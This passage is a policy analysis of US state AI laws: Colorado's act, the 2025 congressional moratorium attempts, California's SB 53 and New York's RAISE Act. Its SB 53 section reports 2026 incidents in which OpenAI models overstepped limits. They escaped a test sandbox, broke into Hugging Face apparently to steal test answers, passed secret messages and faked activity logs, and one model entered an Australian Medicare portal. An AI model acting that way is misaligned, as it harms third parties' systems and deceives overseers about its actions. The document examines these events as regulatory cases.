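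But breadth did not stop Colorado from passing the 2024 Act, and the replacement is nearly as broad. It still covers employers, lenders, landlords and schools, and it does not exempt any of them for being small. Even so, the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), a record of the Senate committee hearing, lists twelve witnesses in favor, ten who wanted amendments, one who was neutral and none opposed. The supporters included the state's hospital association, its association of school executives and its technology trade group. The main change from the 2024 Act was that the duties were lighter.

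Exemptions probably also helped the law survive, perhaps by excusing the industries best able to fight it. The final law exempts hospitals and other health-care organizations from most of its requirements, except in employment decisions, and treats insurers as compliant if they follow the state's existing insurance rules on algorithms.

SB 1047 supports the same conclusion, because it would have imposed heavy duties on very few companies and was still vetoed. A handful of bills cannot prove a rule, but in these cases heavy duties predicted trouble better than broad coverage did. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. If he was right, narrowing a bill to the biggest AI developers removes many opponents but keeps the ones with the most money and the strongest reasons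 to fight. Ordinary businesses can overcome the difficulty of organizing because they already belong to chambers of commerce and trade associations. Even in Colorado, though, the company that sued was a frontier developer.

Laws on a single use of AI have fared better than laws on all consequential decisions. Two weeks after signing SB 26-189, Polis signed the Chatbot Safety Act, which requires operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and disclose that they are talking to a machine (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). In 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy. Its 2024 hiring law forbids employers to use AI with discriminatory effects and requires them to notify workers. That law applies to employers across the state and, like Colorado's original Act, covers unintended discrimination, but it does not require risk programs or annual assessments.

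A law on one use can also carry a much heavier penalty. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, took effect in August 2026 with penalties of $500,000 per violation, 25 times Colorado's. Few businesses want to defend that practice, but xAI sued, again with the Justice Department's support (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). xAI has appealed.

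## The 2025 moratorium: Congress tries to stop state AI laws without replacing them

In May 2025, days after Colorado's legislators failed to agree on how to amend their AI Act, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. They put this moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

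### What the House text would have blocked

DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) reproduces the central clause, which barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace" human decisions. This definition would have covered the Denver employer's hiring software and also a much simpler statistical formula. Because the clause banned enforcement, it applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

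*Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a defense of the proposal, says states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. Before the floor vote, the House also exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP.

Most disputes would have been about the equal-treatment exception. Colorado's civil rights law forbids discriminatory hiring whether a manager or a program makes the choice, so the state could have kept enforcing it. The Colorado AI Act required yearly assessments only from employers that used AI, so the state could not have enforced it. A law on frontier models would, almost by definition, not have qualified for the exception, since no other product takes 10^26 operations to train. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break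 Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* concluded that the text seemed aimed at Colorado's law and at bills like SB 1047.

### From a direct ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule excludes provisions with no budgetary effect or only an incidental one. The House had paired the moratorium with $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. This argument was weak, because a state law on, for example, political deepfakes does not stop a federal agency from buying software.

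Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed tying the moratorium more directly to money by withholding federal broadband grants from states that regulated AI. His version changed twice within a month.

| Version | Length | How it would have bound states | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | Ten years | Directly, in every state | Laws that ease the use of AI; laws that treat AI and other systems alike; criminal penalties |
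| Senate, June 5 | Ten years | As a condition of federal broadband grants | Similar, but without the one for criminal penalties |
| Senate, late June | Ten years | As a condition of $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure | Similar |
| Compromise, June 29 | Five years | The same condition | Also names child safety and people's voices and likenesses, if the law puts no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

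The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, decided on June 21 that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule, according to CFO Dive. But senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the new money was only 1.2 percent of the $42.45 billion broadband program. She argued that the text let the Commerce Department take back grants it had already promised and attach the AI condition when it reissued them. Cruz denied this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

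Split equally among fifty states, the new fund comes to $10 million per state and the whole program to about $850 million. Many states might have given up $10 million to keep their AI laws, but few could have afforded to lose $850 million.

### The case for a moratorium

Supporters relied most on what they called the patchwork argument. A company that sells software nationwide may have to learn and follow every state's rules, and much of that cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. If each state's rules cost $20,000 a year to follow, following all fifty states' rules would cost $1 million, whether the company had ten employees or 100,000. Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, argued in committee that big companies could manage this and small innovative ones could not. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*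 includes a statement from the American Innovators Network, a startup group, that called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry." Governor Polis, who had signed Colorado's Act a year earlier, also backed the moratorium.

Supporters also objected to large states making policy for the whole country. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, said states like California and Colorado should not "regulate AI to death". Developers seldom build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule everywhere, including for people who cannot vote out its legislators. Dunne expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many companies did with the EU's data protection law.

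This is a serious objection to frontier laws, but it weakens the patchwork argument against them, because a developer that follows California's rules everywhere has only one set of rules. The patchwork argument is stronger against laws on uses such as hiring, where an employer may have to give different notices in different states.

Cruz's committee added that the pause would help the United States "beat China in the AI race", but offered no estimate of how much state laws had slowed American developers. Obernolte presented the moratorium as a way to allow time for a federal framework and hoped it would not have to last the full ten years.

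Frazier and Thierer responded to the criticism that Congress was removing state rules without replacing them by noting that laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products would still apply to AI. They also cited precedents from the 1990s, when Congress limited state regulation of telecommunications and state taxes on the internet without creating equivalent federal rules.

Their main example of a burden on small firms was weaker. They warned that New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill would impose reporting and audit costs on "smaller labs and startups". But the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed that June applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million training models (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Frontier bills covered so few companies that the objection about small firms largely didn't apply to them.

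### The case against it

Opponents' main complaint was that the moratorium came with no federal standard. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress contrasted it with the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal floor. The Center also thought the internet tax precedent was a poor match because that law covered one well-defined activity. The moratorium would have lasted ten years, which is a long time in AI, and the Center pointed out that large language models did not exist a decade earlier.

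The moratorium would also have blocked many popular laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Cantwell gave examples in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Maine had just required companies to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot when they might mistake it for a person. Washington and Montana let political candidates sue over deepfakes. New York was considering a bill to make chatbots offer a suicide hotline to users who mention self-harm. Cantwell also included a 1981 Arkansas ban on automated telemarketing calls. The moratorium's definitions were loose enough to make that claim plausible, though nobody in Congress was trying to protect robocalls.

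Supporters answered that states could still enforce technology-neutral laws on child safety and fraud, and could write more of them. A state can forbid discrimination without mentioning AI, but it can't write a technology-neutral law requiring businesses to tell customers that they are talking to a machine, because that duty has no equivalent for human staff.

### How the opposition crossed party lines

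Republican-led states had passed many of these laws. On June 27, seventeen Republican Governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium from a bill the governors otherwise supported. The group included Sarah Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Bill Lee of Tennessee. The governors cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and Utah's rule that businesses disclose their use of AI. They acknowledged the competition with China but refused to "sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity" of Americans for it.

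Forty state attorneys general also objected, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. San Jose Inside's *California AI Rules Safe after Senate Strips Moratorium from Budget Bill* also lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opponents. Governors were defending their states' powers, while many advocacy groups cared more about children or workers. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators also worried about losing broadband grants.

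Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the decisive senator. She wanted to keep her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on the five-year version, with an exemption meant to protect laws like it. That evening Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the exemption would probably fail. It covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies. They also expected that companies could sue states over whether a law qualified, so even one that did might face years of litigation.

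Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, IAPP reported. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and online privacy. She and Cantwell then offered the amendment that removed the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025).

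The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, attributes the defeat to poor drafting and the awkward workarounds that the budget rules required, and doubts that nearly all senators oppose preempting state AI laws.

### The second attempt, in the defense bill

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On November 18 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025). His AI adviser, David Sacks, led the effort. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) names Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen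 Horowitz among the companies that wanted a federal standard to override state laws.

Supporters never settled on a public text. Some drafts would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, partly answering the main objection to the earlier moratorium. But the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaders of the armed services committees did not want the provision.

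Much of the summer's opposition returned. Blackburn and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, still wanted states to be able to protect children from chatbots. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech". On November 25, attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to congressional leaders opposing it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The signers included the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and South Carolina.

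Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* reports that lawmakers released the final text without it on December 7. The president turned to an executive order.

### Did the threat make states write narrower bills?

There is little evidence that the proposed moratorium led state lawmakers to narrow their AI bills. Several sponsors cut back their bills in the spring of 2025, but most did so before the House proposed the moratorium. In Texas, Representative Capriglione had replaced his bill with a narrower one in March. Colorado's Senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, had proposed narrowing the state's AI Act, but his proposal died when the legislative session ended in early May.

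If the moratorium proposal changed any state's bill, it was most likely Connecticut's. State Senator James Maroney removed the rules on algorithmic discrimination from his bill about a week after the moratorium appeared. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles*, which reported the change, attributes states' retreat from AI regulation to resistance from business groups, governors and Republicans in Washington. It says the moratorium raised the stakes, but does not link it to Maroney's decision. Maroney blamed venture capital's influence over the Trump administration and the states. Connecticut's governor had also threatened to veto a similar bill the year before.

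State legislators kept pushing frontier bills while the moratorium was pending. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Later that month, Representative Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a frontier bill that required annual outside audits.

In California, Senator Wiener called the moratorium "truly gross" in May (Fortune, 2025). On July 8, a week after the Senate vote, he expanded SB 53, which had mainly covered whistleblowers and public computing, to require safety frameworks and incident reports. He may have waited for the vote, but California's expert report had also come out in June, and Encode AI (2025), a co-sponsor of the bill, credited the report's recommendations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes Wiener's summary of one difference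 from SB 1047: "No liability". Phillips-Robins and Singer trace the decision to leave out liability to the fight over SB 1047.

Legislators did lighten SB 53 later that summer. They added an audit requirement in July but removed it before passing the bill in September, when Congress was again discussing a moratorium. The timing is consistent with a fear of preemption, but CSIS interprets the reversal as a sign of a lack of agreement about audits. Legislators may also have worried privately about Congress.

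The moratorium's wording is another reason to doubt that it made state laws narrow. It would have blocked laws that singled out AI and spared those that treated it like other technology, so a legislator trying to avoid the moratorium would have written a general law on fraud or discrimination. A law that applied only to the largest AI models would have been among the easiest to challenge, however few companies it covered.

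## California's SB 53: disclosure duties for a few large developers

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Three weeks later, Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on their advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but it does not set a minimum level of safety for their models.

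### What the experts advised

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They called their approach "trust but verify". Developers know more about their models than any government does, so the state would trust them to design their own safety practices. It would then require them to disclose those practices, and it would give outsiders ways to check them, such as independent evaluations, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

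The experts cited the tobacco industry as a warning because it knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. A company that must publish its risk assessments cannot hide such knowledge as easily.

They also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 follows this advice by excluding information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Under this test, a model that repeats a textbook's description of a pathogen adds no marginal risk, but one that coaches an amateur through making the pathogen might.

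The experts thought no single threshold would suit every policy. They wanted lawmakers to be able to update the numbers and, if necessary, use a different measure. They cited the EU's AI Act, which starts from 10^25 operations but lets regulators also consider a model's test results or its number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert regulators to a dangerous model below the limit.

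The experts were more doubtful about thresholds based on a company's size, which they called "generally undesirable". A small company can build a dangerous model, and a revenue test may catch a big company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 combines a revenue test with a compute threshold, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The combination doesn't address small companies that build dangerous models.

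Tech Policy Press (2025) criticized the report for leaving out liability and predicted that the omission would stall liability bills until at least 2026. SB 53 gives people harmed by a model no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under existing law.

### Three developers under the law

SB 53 calls a company a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous calendar year.

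Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies. Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has annual revenue of $20 billion. Birch has used the same amount of computing but has revenue of only $80 million. Cedar has revenue of $5 billion, but its biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Duty | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | Yes | No | No |
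| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments | Yes, but only basic facts | No |
| Send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes, and about whether it follows its framework | Yes | No |
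| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes, and give them an anonymous internal channel | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty under the act | $1 million per violation | None | None |

Birch is unusual because its training run, at $100 million per 10^26 operations, would have cost $200 million, two and a half times its yearly revenue. It must therefore have relied on investors. If Alder bought a controlling stake in Birch, Birch would become a large frontier developer, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

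Birch's duties are also hard to enforce. According to the text in AGORA, only a large frontier developer can incur SB 53's civil penalty, so the attorney general could not fine Birch under the act for concealing an incident. He might instead try California's general law on unfair competition, under which a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. Birch's safety staff could sue the company if it retaliated against them.

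Cedar has no duties under SB 53, although its revenue is ten times the threshold for a "large" frontier developer. It would come under the law if it used more than another 5 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune its model. It would also become a frontier developer on the day it began training a successor that it intended to take past the compute limit.

### What developers must disclose

A safety framework must cover ten subjects. Among other things, Alder must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, whether it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

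SB 53 lets developers choose their own answers. Alder could satisfy the law by writing that it hires outside evaluators when it sees fit. But it must then follow its framework, because breaking it is a violation. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer to promise little. Alder may change the framework if it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason.

The transparency reports differ greatly between the two tiers. Birch must give its website and contact details, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Alder must also report what it found when it assessed the model for catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. Both companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed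 and why, as far as they safely can.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so the public sees only a yearly summary with the names removed.

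The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to her dismissal, she wins unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

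*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed this group. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect an outside tester whom Alder hires to probe its models, or an Alder engineer in another department who notices a danger. California's general whistleblower law still covers the engineer, but only if she has reason to believe that the company is breaking a law. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger even if it is legal.

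The penalties are small for companies of this size. Alder takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### Local rules and federal standards

SB 53 overrides only local rules on frontier developers and catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could still regulate how landlords in the city use AI.

The law also lets developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's. Cal OES must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is roughly as strict as the state's rules, or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal document, and violates California law if it doesn't.

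This could make a voluntary federal standard binding. If the Commerce Department published guidance asking developers to report the same incidents within ten days, no federal agency could punish a company for ignoring it. But if Cal OES designated the guidance and Alder chose to follow it, California could fine Alder for a late report. The arrangement applies only to incident reports, so California would still require Alder's safety framework and transparency reports.

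SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore override parts of the law for particular companies by contract, without an act of Congress.

### What legislators removed before passage

Earlier in the summer of 2025, an Assembly committee had made the bill stricter. Its changes included requiring developers to disclose when a model exceeded their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September, legislators had loosened the bill again. A second Assembly analysis, dated September 11, lists the cuts they made "to address opposition concerns".

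| Provision | Earlier in 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changing which developers the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Models below the compute limit | Some included | Excluded |
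| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | More of them require actual harm |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The attorney general's power would have mattered most to companies like Birch and Cedar, because he could have extended the law to smaller developers as training became cheaper, without a new bill. The Department of Technology can only recommend such a change, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

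Dropping the audits left the biggest gap in the experts' plan. They had recommended independent evaluation so that nobody would have to rely on a developer's own claims about safety. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any.

It is harder to establish who asked for each cut. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, these three thanked Wiener for his recent amendments but asked for 60 days to correct violations, the same period Colorado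 later adopted, and objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error.

Their letter argued that a law against catastrophic risk should not excuse small developers, and quoted the experts' warning about size thresholds. It did not ask for a higher revenue limit. This was a fair criticism of the law's logic, but it came from groups that also complained about the law's cost, and dropping the revenue test would have given Birch all of Alder's duties. It also would not have covered the groups' own example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because the models that had made it famous used far less than 10^26 operations by the company's own figures.

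Newsom's office also worked on the bill. In the governor's signing announcement (Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". Wiener later told KQED that they had worked to produce a bill "that he would sign" (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). After one veto, Wiener had good reason to accept cuts that the governor wanted. Industry pressure and the fear of a second veto probably reinforced each other, since the governor was listening to the same companies.

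Anthropic supported the final bill. It told the legislature that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed, and would keep companies from dropping those practices to get ahead. By this account, the remaining duties would require little change from the leading developers as long as they kept following those practices.

### The first year

Several companies had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. In its letter, Anthropic named itself, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. Meta has published a second version of its framework, which describes regular exercises to work out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. SB 53 does not require the state to list the companies the law covers, so an outsider who finds no framework on a developer's website cannot easily tell whether the developer is breaking the law or is exempt.

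The law has not stopped companies from weakening their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers, KQED reported in July 2026. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes and explains them.

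The first serious test of the incident rules came that same month. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack in a closed test environment with their safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected them to the outside and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

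OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked him whether the state had received any reports. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow gives no number and says his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53. Cal OES must give the legislature its first summary of incidents in January 2027.

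Snow's conclusion is open to question. A critical safety incident can occur without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to provoke this sort of deception, and OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

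In late August, after Snow had testified, outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring, and a model breaking into another company unprompted is at least some evidence of a higher risk. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the faked logs.

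Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the hack. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, it could still owe a penalty under SB 53 if it broke its own safety framework or misled the public about following it.

### Would California have heard about the Medicare breach?

On June 18, 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public, an OpenAI model researching Australian health-care costs broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the model found it could make the server run instructions sent through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to a government server, but investigators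 had not confirmed this when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) appeared. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found any sign that it reached patients' records.

The breach probably falls outside all four of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered model weights, leading to death or injury.** Nobody touched the model's weights.
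- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.** The model did carry out something like a cyberattack without human supervision. But it came nowhere near the law's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** OpenAI arguably lost control of the model, but nobody was hurt.
- **Deceiving the developer.** The model exploited a weakness in Australia's server. The published accounts do not describe it as deceiving OpenAI.

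SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the computing already used to train it, so if the model was still in training, it may not yet have passed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The deadline would have run from the discovery of the breach. OpenAI says it found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. Counting from August 15, a report to California would have been due by August 30. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on September 10, almost four weeks after the discovery and 84 days after the breach. Even a timely report would have gone to Cal OES, and SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim. The state could have passed the report to the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

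A broader definition could still require actual harm and cover this case if it counted intrusions into other people's systems as harm. OpenAI proposed something close to that on August 21, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI says it had already discovered the Medicare breach by then, and it had not yet told Australia. The breach would probably qualify under OpenAI's proposal, although a company could dispute whether file names are confidential information.

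### Calls to strengthen the law

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, a law designed to be updated. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a shutdown requirement, which he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

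Two reports in November 2026 judged what SB 53 still lacked. In *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment team calls the law "a critical first step" whose main value is the evidence it produces for later policy. The team thinks California must expand its capacity for outside evaluation, make sure the government learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group, worked on the report before moving to Anthropic, and another contributor now works at Cal OES. These ties gave the team reason to defend the law, which makes its admission that the state may not be learning of enough serious incidents somewhat more credible.

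The Newsom administration went further in its own report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, released on November 18. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), the report recommends mandatory independent oversight, enforceable safety standards and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. It also proposes banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

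These recommendations would bring back much of what Newsom rejected in 2024 and what legislators cut in 2025. They would also change the kind of law California has, because a company can satisfy a disclosure rule by describing its practices accurately, while a safety standard sets requirements for the practices themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, and legislators have already proposed amendments. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audits of frontier developers, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

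## New York's RAISE Act: how lobbying and election money shaped a frontier law

New York's legislature passed a frontier law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it on December 19, but only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of it with California's text. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. One of the sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores, was by then running for Congress, and groups funded by AI companies and investors spent more than $17 million on his primary.

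### Three versions of the act

The act lost its strongest provisions in two rounds of changes, six months apart. Open States, a site that tracks state bills, lists June 3 as the date of the last draft with mandatory audits and June 9 as the date of the version that passed. The table compares the Senate's June 3 draft with the bill that passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the amendment that replaced it (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

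| Provision | Draft of June 3, 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million; any model distilled from one | The same, but distilled models only above $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who owes the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
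| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban |
| Independent audits | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None |
| Incidents to report | Events that show a higher risk, even if nobody is hurt | The same | Mostly events that have caused harm |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
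| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | The same | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Agency in charge | Homeland security division | Homeland security division and attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The change from a cost test to SB 53's revenue test matters most for companies that spend heavily on training but have relatively little revenue, such as the hypothetical Birch, which has $80 million in revenue and spent $200 million on a training run. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on Birch, while the amended act, like SB 53, imposes only a few. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives a likely real example, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue but is thought to be doing large training runs.

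The loss of the clause on distilled models probably mattered less than it seems, because the clause would mainly have covered the smaller models of companies that were already large developers. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Even with the clause, the act would have applied only to companies that had spent $100 million in total on frontier models. If Cedar, whose own models fall below the compute limit, had distilled another company's frontier model for $6 million, it could have made fifteen more like it before the act applied.

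In some respects the amended act is broader than the bill it replaced. It drops the $100 million cost minimum, so a training run above 10^26 operations will count even if it costs only $50 million. It also lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50 and adds cyberattacks and loss of control to the listed harms.

### Incident reports and the new office

The amended act kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but changed which events trigger it. Under the June bill, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copies Alder's weights in March and hurts nobody until November, the 72 hours start in November.

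San Francisco Public Press compared the two texts and concluded that companies would report almost nothing until people had been hurt or a billion dollars lost. That is mostly right, but it overlooks SB 53's exception for models that deceive their developers, which New York copied.

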